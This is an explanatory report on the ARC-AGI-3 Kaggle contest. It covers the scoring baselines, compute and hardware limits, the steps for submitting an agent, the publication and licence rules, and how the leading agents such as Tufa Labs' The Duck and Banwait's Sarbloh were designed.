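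Switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median reduced this problem on levels that many people completed. The Foundation describes the new baseline as resistant to outliers and representative of strong human play. But on a level that only two people completed, the baseline is the slower one's action count. Every agent that reaches the level is then scored leniently if that person wandered around for a while, or harshly if both people happened to see the answer at once.

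Averaging over 55 environments evens out much of this noise, so it should have little effect on comparisons between agents with clearly different scores. It matters more for the Grand Prize, which requires 100% in every environment. Whether an agent wins could depend on a late level where the baseline is unusually low because the two or three people who set it played unusually well.

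## Building and submitting an agent within the compute limits

A score counts towards the $700,000 only if the agent earns it on Kaggle's computers, without outside help and within nine hours on one graphics card. Entering is easy because the Foundation supplies a working agent that picks random moves, but making a good agent run within these limits is much harder.

### From the starter kit to a submission

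ARC Prize provides a starter kit that handles nearly everything except the agent's strategy. An entrant works through these steps:

1. Create a Kaggle account, accept the competition's rules and create an access token, which lets the kit upload files to that account.
2. Download the kit, save the token in its folder and run `make setup`. This requires Python 3.12 but no graphics card.
3. Write the agent in `agent/my_agent.py`, the only file that normally needs editing.
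4. Run `make play-local` to try the agent on the public environments. The kit downloads the games the first time and then works offline. For a quicker check, `make verify-local` plays two games in about 30 seconds.
5. Enter the Kaggle username in a settings file and run `make submit`. Despite its name, this command only packs the agent into a notebook (a document containing code that Kaggle can run) and uploads it.
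6. When `make status` reports that the notebook is complete, open it on Kaggle, click "Submit to Competition" and choose the results file. Only this click uses up one of the day's submissions.

The agent file has two methods. `choose_action` receives all the frames so far and returns the next move, and `is_done` decides whether to stop playing. In an example from ARC Prize's documentation, the agent stops only when it has won the game. A competitive agent also needs a rule for giving up, because moves on a level it never completes use time it could spend on other games, even though they don't lower its score.

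Kaggle's rules page lists the daily submission limit, the maximum team size and who may enter. The daily limit can delay a team that wants to compare many versions of its agent. After SciLayer Systems submitted its first two versions, it had seven more waiting because of the limit.

### The two runs

Kaggle runs each notebook twice. The first run checks that the code works and produces a placeholder results file. The second run starts after the entrant clicks "Submit to Competition", and the agent then plays the hidden environments and earns its score.

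SciLayer Systems' *ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle Gateway Deployment Specification* describes how an agent can pass the first run and still fail the second. During the second run, a game server inside Kaggle's closed system sends the frames, records the moves and writes the real results. SciLayer's early notebooks failed because they tried to connect to ARC Prize's public server, which requires internet access. Kaggle reported only "a system error" and advised resubmitting. After SciLayer switched to the method used in the starter kit, its first agent scored 0.03% on the leaderboard and its second 0.00%.

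Entrants can avoid this failure by not changing the kit's notebook code. Running out of time is harder to prevent, because an agent that finishes two games comfortably may still be too slow for the full set. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle*, a guide to running one of OpenAI's open-weight models in the contest, warns that setting the time limit per game too high causes the error "scorecard not produced in time". The whole run then fails, including the games the agent has already played.

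### Which hidden games count

An agent in the contest apparently plays more than the 55 fully private environments. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano et al., 2026) reports 110 hidden games in a contest run, half of which count toward the live ranking. The total of 110 matches the 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments combined.

Scores on the semi-private set probably determine the live ranking, while scores on the fully private set probably determine the prizes. ARC Prize uses this arrangement in the ARC-AGI-2 track, and it makes sense here too because the semi-private games are less secret.

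Using a separate set of games for the final scoring also limits what a team can gain from repeated submissions. Every submission returns a score, so a team that submits often can keep whatever changes happen to raise it, without ever seeing a game. Those changes may not help on the other 55 environments. The daily quota slows this kind of tuning.

Scores on the public games are a poor guide to leaderboard scores. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed entrant in June found them unreliable. The agent built by Onoda and colleagues scored about 0.46% on public games that its model had not trained on, and 0.20% on the leaderboard.

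### Choosing the hardware

Entrants can choose from four hardware settings. The memory figures below are for the graphics cards and leave out the computer's ordinary memory.

| Setting | Hardware | Graphics memory | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu` | No graphics card | None | Random play, search and hand-written rules |
| `t4` | Two Nvidia T4s | 2 × 16 GB | Small models and early tests (the default) |
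| `p100` | One Nvidia P100 | 16 GB | Small models that need a single card |
| `rtx6000` | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | Large language models and heavy training during play |

The P100 has no more memory than one T4, although ARC Prize describes it as a "single big-memory GPU". *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) used a Kaggle machine with a P100 for experiments on five public games, but ran its language models on the CPU instead of the GPU. The models had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

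The RTX PRO 6000 GPU is available only to notebooks in the ARC-AGI-3 contest. It uses up an entrant's GPU allowance faster than the other GPUs do, so ARC Prize advises against it for early tests. But a serious entry based on a language model has little alternative. The machine with this GPU also has 176 GB of system memory, according to Banwait.

The contest bans internet access during the run, so the agent cannot use GPT, Claude or Gemini, or download anything. The entrant has to attach the model's parameters and any extra software to the notebook beforehand.

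### What fits in 96 GB

The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters and the number of bits per parameter. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB. At 8 bits it needs 27 GB, usually with only a small loss of quality.

The three winning agents in June used models of about this size. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' agent used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, and the other two used a Gemma model from Google with 31 billion. The Gemma model would take up 62 GB at 16 bits or 31 GB at 8.

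Larger models also fit, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose roughly 120 billion parameters need about 60 GB at about 4 bits each. ARC Prize offers a template that uses it, but warns that the model runs slowly on this hardware and recommends calling it only for moves that need its reasoning. The second- and third-place entrants in June both started from this template and replaced the model with Gemma.

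The parameters can't use all the memory, because a language model also needs space for its record of the game so far. Without that record, it would have to process the earlier frames again before each move. A single frame can take up a lot of space. Banwait's first method for describing frames in text used about 3,500 tokens per frame (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A later version moved the layout into a picture and needed only about 370 tokens of text. The GPT-OSS template passes on only the last two steps to save space.

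### What fits in nine hours

An agent that plays the 110 games one after another in nine hours has an average of just under five minutes per game, less than the 8.1 minutes that the median successful human attempt took.

In Banwait's test on the public set, the agent had 8.2 hours for 25 games, or about 20 minutes per game, roughly four times as long as the contest allows.

Onoda and colleagues kept 24 minutes in reserve, which left about 280 seconds per game. The table divides that time by the number of actions. The last column is a rough upper limit for a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. It assumes that the card reads memory at about 1.6 terabytes a second and must read every parameter once per token, which gives about 60 tokens a second.

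| Actions per game | Time per action | Tokens the model can write per action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 seconds | About 340 |
| 200 | 1.4 seconds | About 80 |
| 380 | 0.74 seconds | About 40 |

A model can write a few short paragraphs of reasoning before each move with 340 tokens, but only a sentence or two with 40. The GPT-OSS template's example setting is 50 actions, which is too few to finish many games because people take about that many on level 6 of vc33 alone.

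Entrants can work around this in several ways. If an agent plays several games at once, the card can read the parameters once to generate a token for each game, which raises total output several times over. Each extra game needs its own record in memory, so it helps to choose a model that leaves much of the 96 GB free. An agent can also plan several moves at a time, or give up early on games where it is making no progress and spend the time on others.

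Compute limits can constrain even an agent that uses a small model. Onoda and colleagues' agent predicts the effect of each move with a network of only 35 million parameters, but it takes 0.74 seconds per action, mostly because it retrains the network after every move. At that speed, it can take about 380 actions in a game controlled by keys, and fewer in a game with clicks, where it has more possible moves to compare.

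Onoda and colleagues also measured the effect of the time limit by comparing runs of 1,000 actions with the same runs cut off at 380. The share of public-set runs that completed level 1 fell from 46% to 40%, but the agent's RHAE barely changed, from 0.455% to 0.451%. An agent that needs hundreds of extra moves to finish a level scores almost nothing for it, so time for those moves would add little. More time would probably help an agent much more if it used that time to think before each move.

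### What a run costs

Kaggle provides the computers, so entrants do not pay for the contest run. Assuming cloud prices of $2 to $5 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000, nine hours would cost $18 to $45, or 16 to 41 cents per game.

ARC Prize put the cost of the winning entry in the 2025 contest at $0.20 per puzzle. At that price, 110 games would cost $22, though this is only a rough check because the tests are different. In both contests, limits on hardware and time keep the cost down. Testing a commercial model costs the Foundation tens of thousands of dollars, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, or roughly a thousand times as much.

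Neither figure includes the work done before the run, which Kaggle's limits do not cover. Onoda and colleagues trained each version of their network for 13 to 20 hours on six RTX PRO 6000s. That is 78 to 120 hours of graphics-card time, about nine to thirteen times what the contest run allows.

### Why the contest has these limits

The strongest reason for the internet ban is to keep the hidden games secret. An agent with a connection could send them to its developer or to an AI company, and anyone who obtained them could train a model on them. A contest with thousands of teams and tens of thousands of entries could not rely on everyone to behave well. The ban also prevents honest entrants from watching the run that matters, so SciLayer had to work out the cause of its failures from a message with almost no explanation.

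The limits also put teams on more equal terms, because a student's agent runs on the same machine as a well-funded laboratory's. Richer teams still have an advantage, since they can train longer and test far more versions on their own hardware before using a submission.

The Foundation also has a more philosophical reason for limiting compute. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* presents efficiency as part of intelligence, along with the ability to solve problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as efficient, purpose-built methods developed under strict compute limits. RHAE counts only moves, so the contest needs another way to discourage wasted computation between moves.

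A fixed time limit rewards computing efficiency only crudely. An agent that finishes in one hour gets no more credit than one that takes nine, and an agent that needs ten may get no score. The Foundation could have made cost part of the score if its aim were to reward efficiency itself.

### Does the contest only measure small models?

The obvious objection to these rules is that they limit the test to what AI can do on one graphics card, which is much less than it can do without that limit. They exclude the strongest commercial models, and even an open-weight model has less time to reason than it otherwise would.

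Results from the ARC-AGI-2 track give some idea of how much compute limits lower scores. Agents on that track have twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 cards. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an open-weight model scored about 54% on public puzzles without a time limit and 44% on the semi-private set within the contest's limits. The two tests used different puzzles, cards and settings, so the time limit may account for only part of the ten-point difference.

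The objection is right that a contest with no Grand Prize winner shows only that no eligible agent reached 100% on the contest hardware within the time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so the contest result is not the limit for AI in general.

It is less convincing as a complaint that the limits leave too little room for progress. Banwait lists a score of 1.21% for the Tufa Labs agent that won the June milestone prize, but the team finished the contest on 72.56%. The scores may come from different halves of the hidden games, but that could hardly explain a sixtyfold difference. The June agents scored far below what the same kind of machine could support.

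Alibaba and Google train even small Qwen and Gemma models on far more hardware than any contestant can use in the final run. A new open-weight release can raise everyone's scores without a new idea from any entrant, and Tufa Labs credited better base models with part of its progress up to June. Scores therefore depend on the quality of the available open-weight models as well as the ingenuity of the people who build agents around them.

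The Foundation could have limited spending instead of hardware, as it did in a small preview contest in 2025. Agents in that contest could call commercial models if reproducing their results on a handful of games cost less than $1,000. A spending limit would let stronger models compete, but it would also send the fully private games to outside companies, and the Foundation would need new games for the next contest.

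## What entrants must publish to be paid

To receive prize money, entrants must publish the agent that played the Foundation's hidden games. The publication requirement covers every prize on all three tracks. ARC Prize withholds a team's official score until the team has published its solution. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, it also removes any team that is in line for a prize but does not publish.

Tufa Labs' 72.56% is therefore the best result among teams that published. A stronger agent that another team kept private would have no official score.

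### The licence terms

ARC Prize requires entrants to release their own code and methods "under a permissive public domain license", such as CC0 or MIT-0. Any third-party parts they use need at least an open-source licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. ARC Prize used the same wording in 2025.

The four licences ask different things of the next user:

- **CC0:** The author gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone can copy, change or sell the code without crediting the author.
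- **MIT-0:** The author keeps the copyright but permits all the same uses, again without credit. It is the common MIT licence minus the duty to keep the author's notice.
- **Apache-2.0:** Anyone can use the code, even in a closed commercial product. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.
- **GPLv3:** Anyone can use, change and sell the code, but whoever distributes a program built from it must offer the source code under the same licence. Someone who only runs the program, even on a public server, does not have to publish anything.

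An entrant can therefore build on Apache-2.0 code but probably cannot release new code under Apache-2.0 and still be paid. The ordinary MIT licence also looks too strict, because it requires later users to keep the author's notice. A public notebook on Kaggle may carry a different licence label, so it is safest to state CC0 or MIT-0 in the files.

Entrants may mix licences. If a team combines its own CC0 harness with a GPLv3 library, anyone who redistributes the whole agent has to follow GPLv3, but the harness files on their own remain free of conditions.

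The word "methods" is harder to interpret. A copyright licence covers code, but a method can still be under patent after its inventor has published the code. CC0 explicitly does not waive patent rights, and MIT-0 has no explicit patent licence. Neither suggested licence would stop a team from patenting its winning method, though the Foundation can take into account that doing so would clearly go against the spirit of the prize.

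### A typical entry, piece by piece

If a team downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on practice games and writes a harness around it, its entry has five kinds of material.

| Part of the entry | Condition | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The team's harness, prompts and settings | CC0, MIT-0 or similar | None of importance |
| Software libraries and code from other people | Open-source licence that allows sharing | None of importance |
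| Downloaded model | Open-source licence that allows sharing | Do custom model licences count? |
| Fine-tuned weights (the model's parameters after the extra training) | Probably a mixture of both conditions | Which licence applies to the result? |
| Training code and data | CC0 or similar for the team's own code | Does the team have to publish the data? |

#### The downloaded model

An open-weight model may not be fully open source, because its maker may keep the training data and training code private. The Foundation evidently accepts such models, since all three agents it rewarded in June used them.

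It is unclear whether entrants can use models with a custom licence. Meta, for example, has let people share its Llama models but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Such a licence allows public sharing but doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out discrimination between users. In 2025 ARC Prize let entrants use "freely available" external data and pretrained models, a looser standard than the one in its licence terms. The official rules are those entrants accept on Kaggle, and a team should check them before building an agent around a particular model.

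#### Fine-tuned weights

A team that does extra training on someone else's model cannot put the result under CC0, because it has no right to waive conditions that the model's maker set. The sensible solution is for the team to publish the weights under the original model's licence and give up its own rights in the changes. This is easier if the team trained an adapter, a small separate file that contains only the changes.

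Entrants can hardly withhold a fine-tuned agent's weights, even though weights are arguably neither "code" nor "methods". Every prize also requires a reproducible submission, and nobody can run a fine-tuned agent without its weights.

#### Training data

ARC Prize doesn't specify whether "reproducible" means that other people can run the agent again or that they can train it again from the start. Published weights are enough to run it. Retraining also takes the data and the training code, and can need far more computing than the contest run. Since the rule could mean retraining, a cautious team would publish the data too. ARC Prize also doesn't specify how close a second run has to come to the original score, although agents built on language models often play differently each time.

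Releasing practice data can be a problem if a commercial model generated it. Providers commonly restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, so a team that used GPT or Claude should check the terms before promising to release the data.

### Publishing before the score arrives

The order of publication and scoring matters because a team cannot take back its code once it is public. An entrant in the 2026 contest could publish its agent and then learn that it had finished sixth, one place below the last prize. The calendar had no separate publication date for the final ARC-AGI-3 ranking, so in practice teams decided whether to publish in the month between the close of submissions and the results.

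In earlier contests, teams knew more when they decided whether to publish. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) set a publication deadline of 24 November, two weeks after submissions closed, and teams could get a score without publishing. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview contest, ARC Prize required publication only from winners who wanted to accept their prize, though they had only until ten o'clock on the morning after submissions closed.

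The live ranking gives teams a fair idea of where they stand, but it can mislead. Guillermo Barbadillo had 11.94% in a 2025 ranking from ARC Prize, apparently taken before the contest ended. The final score ARC Prize published was 6.53%, just enough for the last of the five prizes.

The 2026 order helps the Foundation because a team can no longer get an official score and then decide whether keeping its method secret is worth more than the prize. But the condition applies only to the submitted agent, so a team can enter a version it is willing to publish and keep a better one private.

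### Paying people to publish in June

The timing problem is worse for the milestone prizes, because rivals still have time to copy what a team publishes. Only agents that were open source by the deadline could compete, so a team had to publish before knowing whether it had placed in the top three.

A team confident of winning the June milestone could publish without losing money even if doing so dropped it from first to second in the final ranking, because the $25,000 milestone prize equalled the difference between the prizes for those places. But $25,000 is only about 3.6% of the $700,000 Grand Prize, so the team would have done better to wait if publishing lowered its chance of winning that prize by more than 3.6 percentage points. For the third-placed team, which got $2,500, the break-even point was below 0.4 points. These figures ignore publicity and any pleasure in sharing. Agents were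 scoring about 1% in June, so few teams can have thought a perfect score likely.

Copying a June winner also had limited value for rivals. They could take Tufa Labs' notebook and learn from ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt the model's play, which could save weeks of work. But if Banwait's figure for that agent is right, the team made nearly all of its progress after publishing.

Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source but does not trace any of the leading December agents to the June notebooks, so it is unclear how much the milestone helped other teams. There is better evidence that entrants borrow from other published work. Two of the three June winners started from the Foundation's template, and ARC Prize says Tufa Labs' June agent resembles a Duke University harness that *ARC-AGI-3* had described in April. Alexis Fox, who led the Duke work, later shared the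 first prize for papers, so the contest rewarded both teams.

The clearest example comes from the ARC-AGI-2 track. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver that uses no neural networks. It runs through all 240 hidden puzzles in less than five minutes, so they used the rest of the twelve-hour limit to run the published program of NVARC, the Nvidia team that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is higher than NVARC's winning score, but the puzzles were different, so the gap is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Without NVARC's code, Case and Danger would have had to write the second solver themselves. They released AlexNot under CC0 in turn.

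### The case for openness

ARC Prize says its main purpose is to speed up progress towards *open* artificial general intelligence by making the best solutions freely available to researchers. It presents the contest as an exchange in which teams get money, publicity and a test on private games, and everyone else gets their methods. At the start of the 2024 contest, ARC Prize's *day 1 update* described the Foundation as a counterweight to closed-source AI companies.

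Openness also makes the results easier to trust, because outsiders can read the winning code and look for tricks that have little to do with intelligence. They cannot repeat the winning run on the secret games, but they can test the agent on the public games or on games of their own.

The argument about a counterweight is weaker, because closed companies can also use the published work. OpenAI or Anthropic could build the ideas from a CC0 agent into a commercial model without having to pay or credit its creators. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation predicts that the best general ideas from independent harnesses will end up inside commercial models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This began as outside research, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

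Even a stricter licence such as GPLv3 would not oblige a company to share its improvements if it only ran the software on its own servers. Licences that also cover use over a network exist, but they would deter some start-ups and researchers from building on a winning agent. Commercial laboratories may benefit most from the published methods because they have the computers to exploit them, but students and small teams get the methods on the same day.

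### Who stays away

OpenAI could not have claimed the $700,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra unless it released the model, which is surely worth far more to the company than the prize. But the internet ban would have excluded Astra even without the open-source condition. The condition matters more to start-ups with a small model that could run on Kaggle's machines and a method they hope to sell.

As soon as the 2024 contest opened, critics objected that $1 million was very little compared with the value of a method that led to AGI. ARC Prize acknowledged that many critics thought this, and answered that it was a non-profit working for open AGI. That explains why it wants entrants to publish, but it does not give someone with a valuable secret method a financial reason to enter.

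The team MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 contest, 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original static puzzles, but it was not eligible to win because it did not publish its solution (ARC Prize, 2024). The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, and the teams below them also moved up. PoohAI, which would otherwise have come sixth, received $5,000. Publishing would not have won MindsAI the larger Grand Prize, which required a score of 85%.

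The loss to other researchers was also limited, since the ARChitects published a solution that scored only two points lower. But the Foundation conceded that paying for open source was "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups, and cited MindsAI as evidence. It knew of at least seven such start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on its test.

Giotto.ai may also have declined to publish in 2025. It led ARC Prize's ranking with 27.08% but is not among the five paid winners, the last of whom scored 6.53%. The final puzzles were different, but a drop below 6.53% seems unlikely. The Foundation's list of winners doesn't explain the company's absence.

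MindsAI returned in 2025, listed as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", and this time it published its method. ARC Prize ranked it third with 12.64% and awarded it $5,000. That was a fifth of what it had turned down the year before, so the size of the prize cannot explain the change. The link with Tufa Labs may explain it, or keeping the method secret may have become less valuable once other teams had published strong solutions.

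## How the best entries played

Tufa Labs won both the June milestone and the final ranking, and its score rose from about 1% to 72.56% between the two. The clearest descriptions of prize-winning agents date from June, when every score was still very low. They show two basic designs. The model either writes programs that play the game, or takes the board as input and outputs its next moves.

| Result | Place | Entrant | Model | Score on hidden games |
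|---|---|---|---|---|
| June milestone | 1 | Tufa Labs, "The Duck" | Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 1.21% |
| June milestone | 2 | Reki | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.87% |
| June milestone | 3 | Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, "forge" | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Not given |
| Final ranking | 1 | Tufa Labs | Not given | 72.56% |
| Final ranking | 2 | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | Not given | Not given |

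The June scores come from Banwait and the December results from Faisal. Faisal does not name the teams that placed third to fifth or the winners of the September milestone.

### The Duck: a model that writes code

Tufa Labs' June agent plays by writing Python. Its harness keeps a live Python session open (programmers call this a REPL), which runs each piece of code as the model writes it and keeps the results for later. Going by ARC Prize's description, one turn works roughly like this:

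1. The harness puts the current state of the game into Python variables.
2. The model inspects the board as a picture, as a grid of text characters, or through a segmentation tool that zooms in on one region. It can choose a different form each time.
3. The model reasons about what it has found and writes code, which can call helper functions.
4. The code runs and sends a move to the game.
5. The model receives the result and starts again.

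Only the move in step 4 affects the score. In ls20, for example, the model could write a function that finds the blue and orange square, works out which tiles the square can reach and returns the shortest route past the plus sign to the black box. It could call the same function on the next level.

A long game produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the Duck continually deletes the oldest messages, keeping only its standing instructions and the recent history. This lets it play until time runs out, but it loses anything it learned early on and has not mentioned since. Facts stored in Python variables should survive, since the Python session is separate from the conversation.

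The team kept the harness small and general. They told ARC Prize that their gains came from giving the model pictures and from better base models, and that hand-made tools made the agent play worse. One likely reason is that a tool contains its author's guesses about the games. The hidden games use many rules that never appear in the public ones, so a tool that helps on the public games can easily mislead the model on the hidden ones.

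ARC Prize calls The Duck a spiritual successor to StochasticGoose, the agent Dries Smit of Tufa Labs used to win the 2025 preview contest, but the two play very differently. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with five members of the team, Smit described StochasticGoose as a brute-force search limited to actions that changed the frame. Its performance collapsed once the score took efficiency into account.

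### Reki and forge: a model that names its next moves

Reki's agent never writes code. On each turn, the harness draws the most recent frames as labelled pictures and asks the model for one reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The reply describes what changed, gives a short plan and lists the next one to four actions. In ls20 it might look like this, with made-up field names:

`{"changed": "square moved up one tile", "plan": "step on the plus sign", "actions": ["up", "up", "left"]}`

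The harness queues these actions and sends them to the game. A reply with four actions takes one model call instead of four, which saves a lot of time when each game has less than five minutes. The later actions are riskier because the model chose them before seeing the effect of the first.

One check repairs broken JSON in the model's replies, and another restricts the agent to actions that the game currently offers. About every ten steps, the model also updates what Reki calls a reflection memory, a set of notes on what it has learned.

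Reki wrote separate rules for clicks, since a random choice among 4,096 cells is almost hopeless. When the agent needs a fallback or wants to explore, it prefers small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. If clicking on one type of object never changes anything, it stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. This limits wasted clicks, which quickly lower the score. On a level with a baseline of ten actions, one extra click lowers it from 100% to 83%, and five lower it to 44%. But ignoring a type of object could backfire in a game where a button works only after the player has done something else.

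Murad's agent, forge, is similar to Reki's but lets its author choose between profiles that switch features on and off. One feature proposes several actions, and a second component, an arbiter, scores them and picks one. Another restricts the agent to safe or reversible moves when the model's confidence is low. The best-scoring run used a profile with all of these features off, so the version of forge that won the prize was a fairly plain agent that took images as input and returned moves.

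The Duck's lead over the second-place entry, 1.21% to 0.87%, is too small to show that writing code works better than choosing moves. Over 55 games, that 0.34-point gap equals about 19% of the score for a single game. Completing the first three levels of one seven-level game at the human baseline would earn 21%, so one lucky game could have reversed the order of the top two, or of forge's profiles.

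### From about 1% to 72.56%

Faisal does not explain how Tufa Labs' final agent worked, but it averaged 72.56%, so it must have reached the later levels of most games and finished many of them. Because scores for unfinished environments are capped, an agent that stopped after five levels in every seven-level game could score at most 54%, and one that stopped after six could score at most 75%.

The agent also had to be fast. If it played all 110 games one after another at 200 actions each, it would have about 1.5 seconds per action. Tufa Labs therefore probably planned many moves per call, played several games at once, or left most of the moves to ordinary code.

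Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but doesn't link either to a particular agent. Symbolic reasoning means working with explicit rules or programs, and test-time adaptation means changing the agent while it plays. Both terms are broad. The Duck's Python could count as symbolic reasoning, and retraining a neural network during a game is certainly test-time adaptation.

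#### How one entrant got from 0.27% to 16.53%

Banwait's entry, Sarbloh, is a better-documented example of progress after June. The first version adapted Prime Agent, a publicly available harness. Prime Agent's developers had reported 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, but Banwait's adaptation never scored above 0.27% on the hidden set. Across ten games, it chose to restart a level more than 350 times and never completed a level.

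The version that scored 16.53% differed in at least four ways:

- **Perception:** A program analyses each frame in about 35 milliseconds without using a neural network. It tracks objects from one frame to the next, lists geometric relations between them and draws a labelled map.
- **Acting:** The model writes Python that sends a series of moves. The harness compares each result with what the code predicted and stops the series at the first surprise.
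- **Speed:** The harness only adds to the end of the conversation, so the graphics card can reuse nearly all of its earlier work.
- **Model:** Banwait lists Qwen 3.8 Flash Next for Sarbloh, a newer model than the Qwen 3.6 in The Duck.

Banwait thinks perception mattered most, and scored several ways of describing a frame against a 28-point answer key. A plain list of cells, objects and colours scored 3. Adding guesses about each object's purpose, with a way to test each guess, raised the score to 20, and adding exact geometric relations raised it to 25.

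This written briefing had a much smaller effect on actual play. Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without it and 63.5% with it. Banwait attributes 72% of the score missed in the run without it, or about 29 percentage points, to wrong beliefs about objects, but the briefing recovered only about four points. Each score comes from a single run, so part of that gain could be luck. Most of Sarbloh's public score evidently came from the model, the pictures, the code and the scheduling.

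Banwait also describes 16.53% as 13.7 times the score of The Duck. The arithmetic is right, but the newer model may account for much of the difference. Commercial models went from 0.50% to 62.7% between March and September in the Foundation's tests, so a large jump from better models alone is plausible. It is also consistent with what Tufa Labs reported in June. No one knows how much of the final 72.56% came from the base model. Finding out would require running the published June and December agents with the same model.

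### Write code or choose moves?

Code helps most in games whose rules are easy to state but tedious to apply. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives the example of ft09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Once the model knows this, a short program can check every tile and list the necessary clicks. A model that chooses clicks one at a time has to repeat the same reasoning for every tile, and could make a mistake each time. The program can also be reused on the next level with almost no extra computing time.

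Banwait's small test on the first level of ls20 also shows that code can help. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 12 actions with a picture and a written breakdown of the board, and 6 when it could also run Python. People need about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, and the level is a tutorial, so the test doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much code helps.

Code is less useful before the model knows the rules, because a program built on a wrong rule produces many wrong moves in a row. Sarbloh's check after every move limits this damage. An entrant could add the same check to an agent like Reki's by asking the model to predict the result of each action in its queue and clearing the queue when a prediction fails.

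A third design does without a language model. Onoda and colleagues used their small prediction network to guide a search program, and tested it on public games that the network had not trained on, with up to 380 actions per run:

| Agent | Runs that completed level 1 |
|---|---|
| Search program alone | 13% |
| Search guided by a fixed network | 19% |
| Search guided by a network that keeps learning during the game | 40% |

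The network was far more useful when it kept learning during the game, which is good evidence that adapting during play helps. But the full agent scored only 0.20% on the leaderboard. It took many more actions than people do and rarely got past the early levels, which carry little weight in the score. An entrant could still combine this kind of learning with a language model that sets goals.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a paper by a researcher at the AI company SingularityNET, describes a coding agent whose code, prompts and complete run records are available to download.

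### Pictures or text?

All three June winners gave their models pictures. In Banwait's test on ls20, Gemini got lost when given a grid of raw numbers but finished quickly when given a picture, which suggests that pictures help. A model reads a grid as one long string, in which a cell and the cell directly below it are 64 numbers apart, so it has to reconstruct the layout before it can reason about the game.

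On a harder level of ls20, Banwait gave the model only screenshots, which show where objects are but not what they do, and the model used up its moves on objects that had no function. When Banwait added a written explanation of each object and the mechanics, the model finished in six actions. This shows that it could plan well enough once it understood the level. No entrant can supply such an explanation for a hidden game, so the agent has to work it out by playing.

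Text can also work if the model processes it with code. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a published harness that saves every board as text and lets Claude Opus 5 search the files and run scripts on them. Its developers report that the model solved all levels without screenshots. Opus 5 is much stronger than any model that fits on Kaggle's machine, so a small model may still need screenshots.

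These results are easier to reconcile if the harness gives the model a picture, which suits it better, and gives its code the exact numbers. The Duck and Sarbloh both do this. Reki sends only pictures, which saves effort but makes the model estimate click coordinates from the image.

### Hand-made tools or none?

The evidence on whether extra aids improved play looks contradictory. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and forge did best with its extras turned off. But Reki won second place with hand-written click rules, and Sarbloh scored slightly higher with its briefing turned on.

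The difference may lie in the information the tools give the model. Banwait advises stating as fact only what code can measure, and presenting everything else as a guess with a quick test. In ls20, code can establish that the drawing outside the playing area has the same shape as the one in the black box, but rotated. Whether the drawing is a key depends on the rules of the game, so code can't establish that. A tool that labels it "key" will sometimes be right, but when the label is wrong, the model may make dozens of moves based on it.

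On the 23 games where Banwait's perception program often guessed wrong about what objects were for, it still reproduced every cell of the grids correctly and kept track of the objects. Measuring tools therefore seem fairly safe to add, but tools that interpret the game or choose moves need much stronger evidence that they help.

Each feature of Reki's agent has its own switch, so an entrant can run the same games with and without one feature and see what changes. A single pair of runs is not enough to judge a small effect, because language models often play differently from one run to the next.

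### What should the agent remember?

Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize in the paper track for work on this problem. According to Faisal, their method gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and lets it search that history with code.

In ls20, such a record might contain every frame and move so far. Suppose the model detects on level 3 that the key has changed colour, but the cause is unclear. It can write a few lines of code to search the saved frames for each colour change and print the square's position at that moment. If the square was always on the same kind of tile, the model has found the cause without taking another action. An agent that had deleted those frames would have to experiment again, and the extra actions would lower its score.

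Faisal gives no test results for the prize-winning paper, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports some for the harness that Fox's group at Duke University built earlier in the year. The harness let a model read files, search text and run commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game tr87 without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

Two games are too few to estimate an average effect, but they show how much it can vary. In tr87, the model evidently could solve the game but lacked a good way to use that ability. In bp35, better access to information made no difference, and the model did far worse than most of the people who failed to finish the game, who still completed at least six levels.

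The agents in this contest handle memory in four main ways.

| Method | Used by | What the model can consult | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest messages | The Duck | Standing instructions and recent turns | Early discoveries disappear |
| Keep a running summary | Reki, forge | Recent frames and the model's own notes | A wrong note can mislead it for a long time |
| Only add to the conversation | Sarbloh | Everything that still fits | The space eventually runs out |
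| Save everything outside the conversation | Fox and co-authors | Any earlier frame or move, through a search | The model has to know what to look for |

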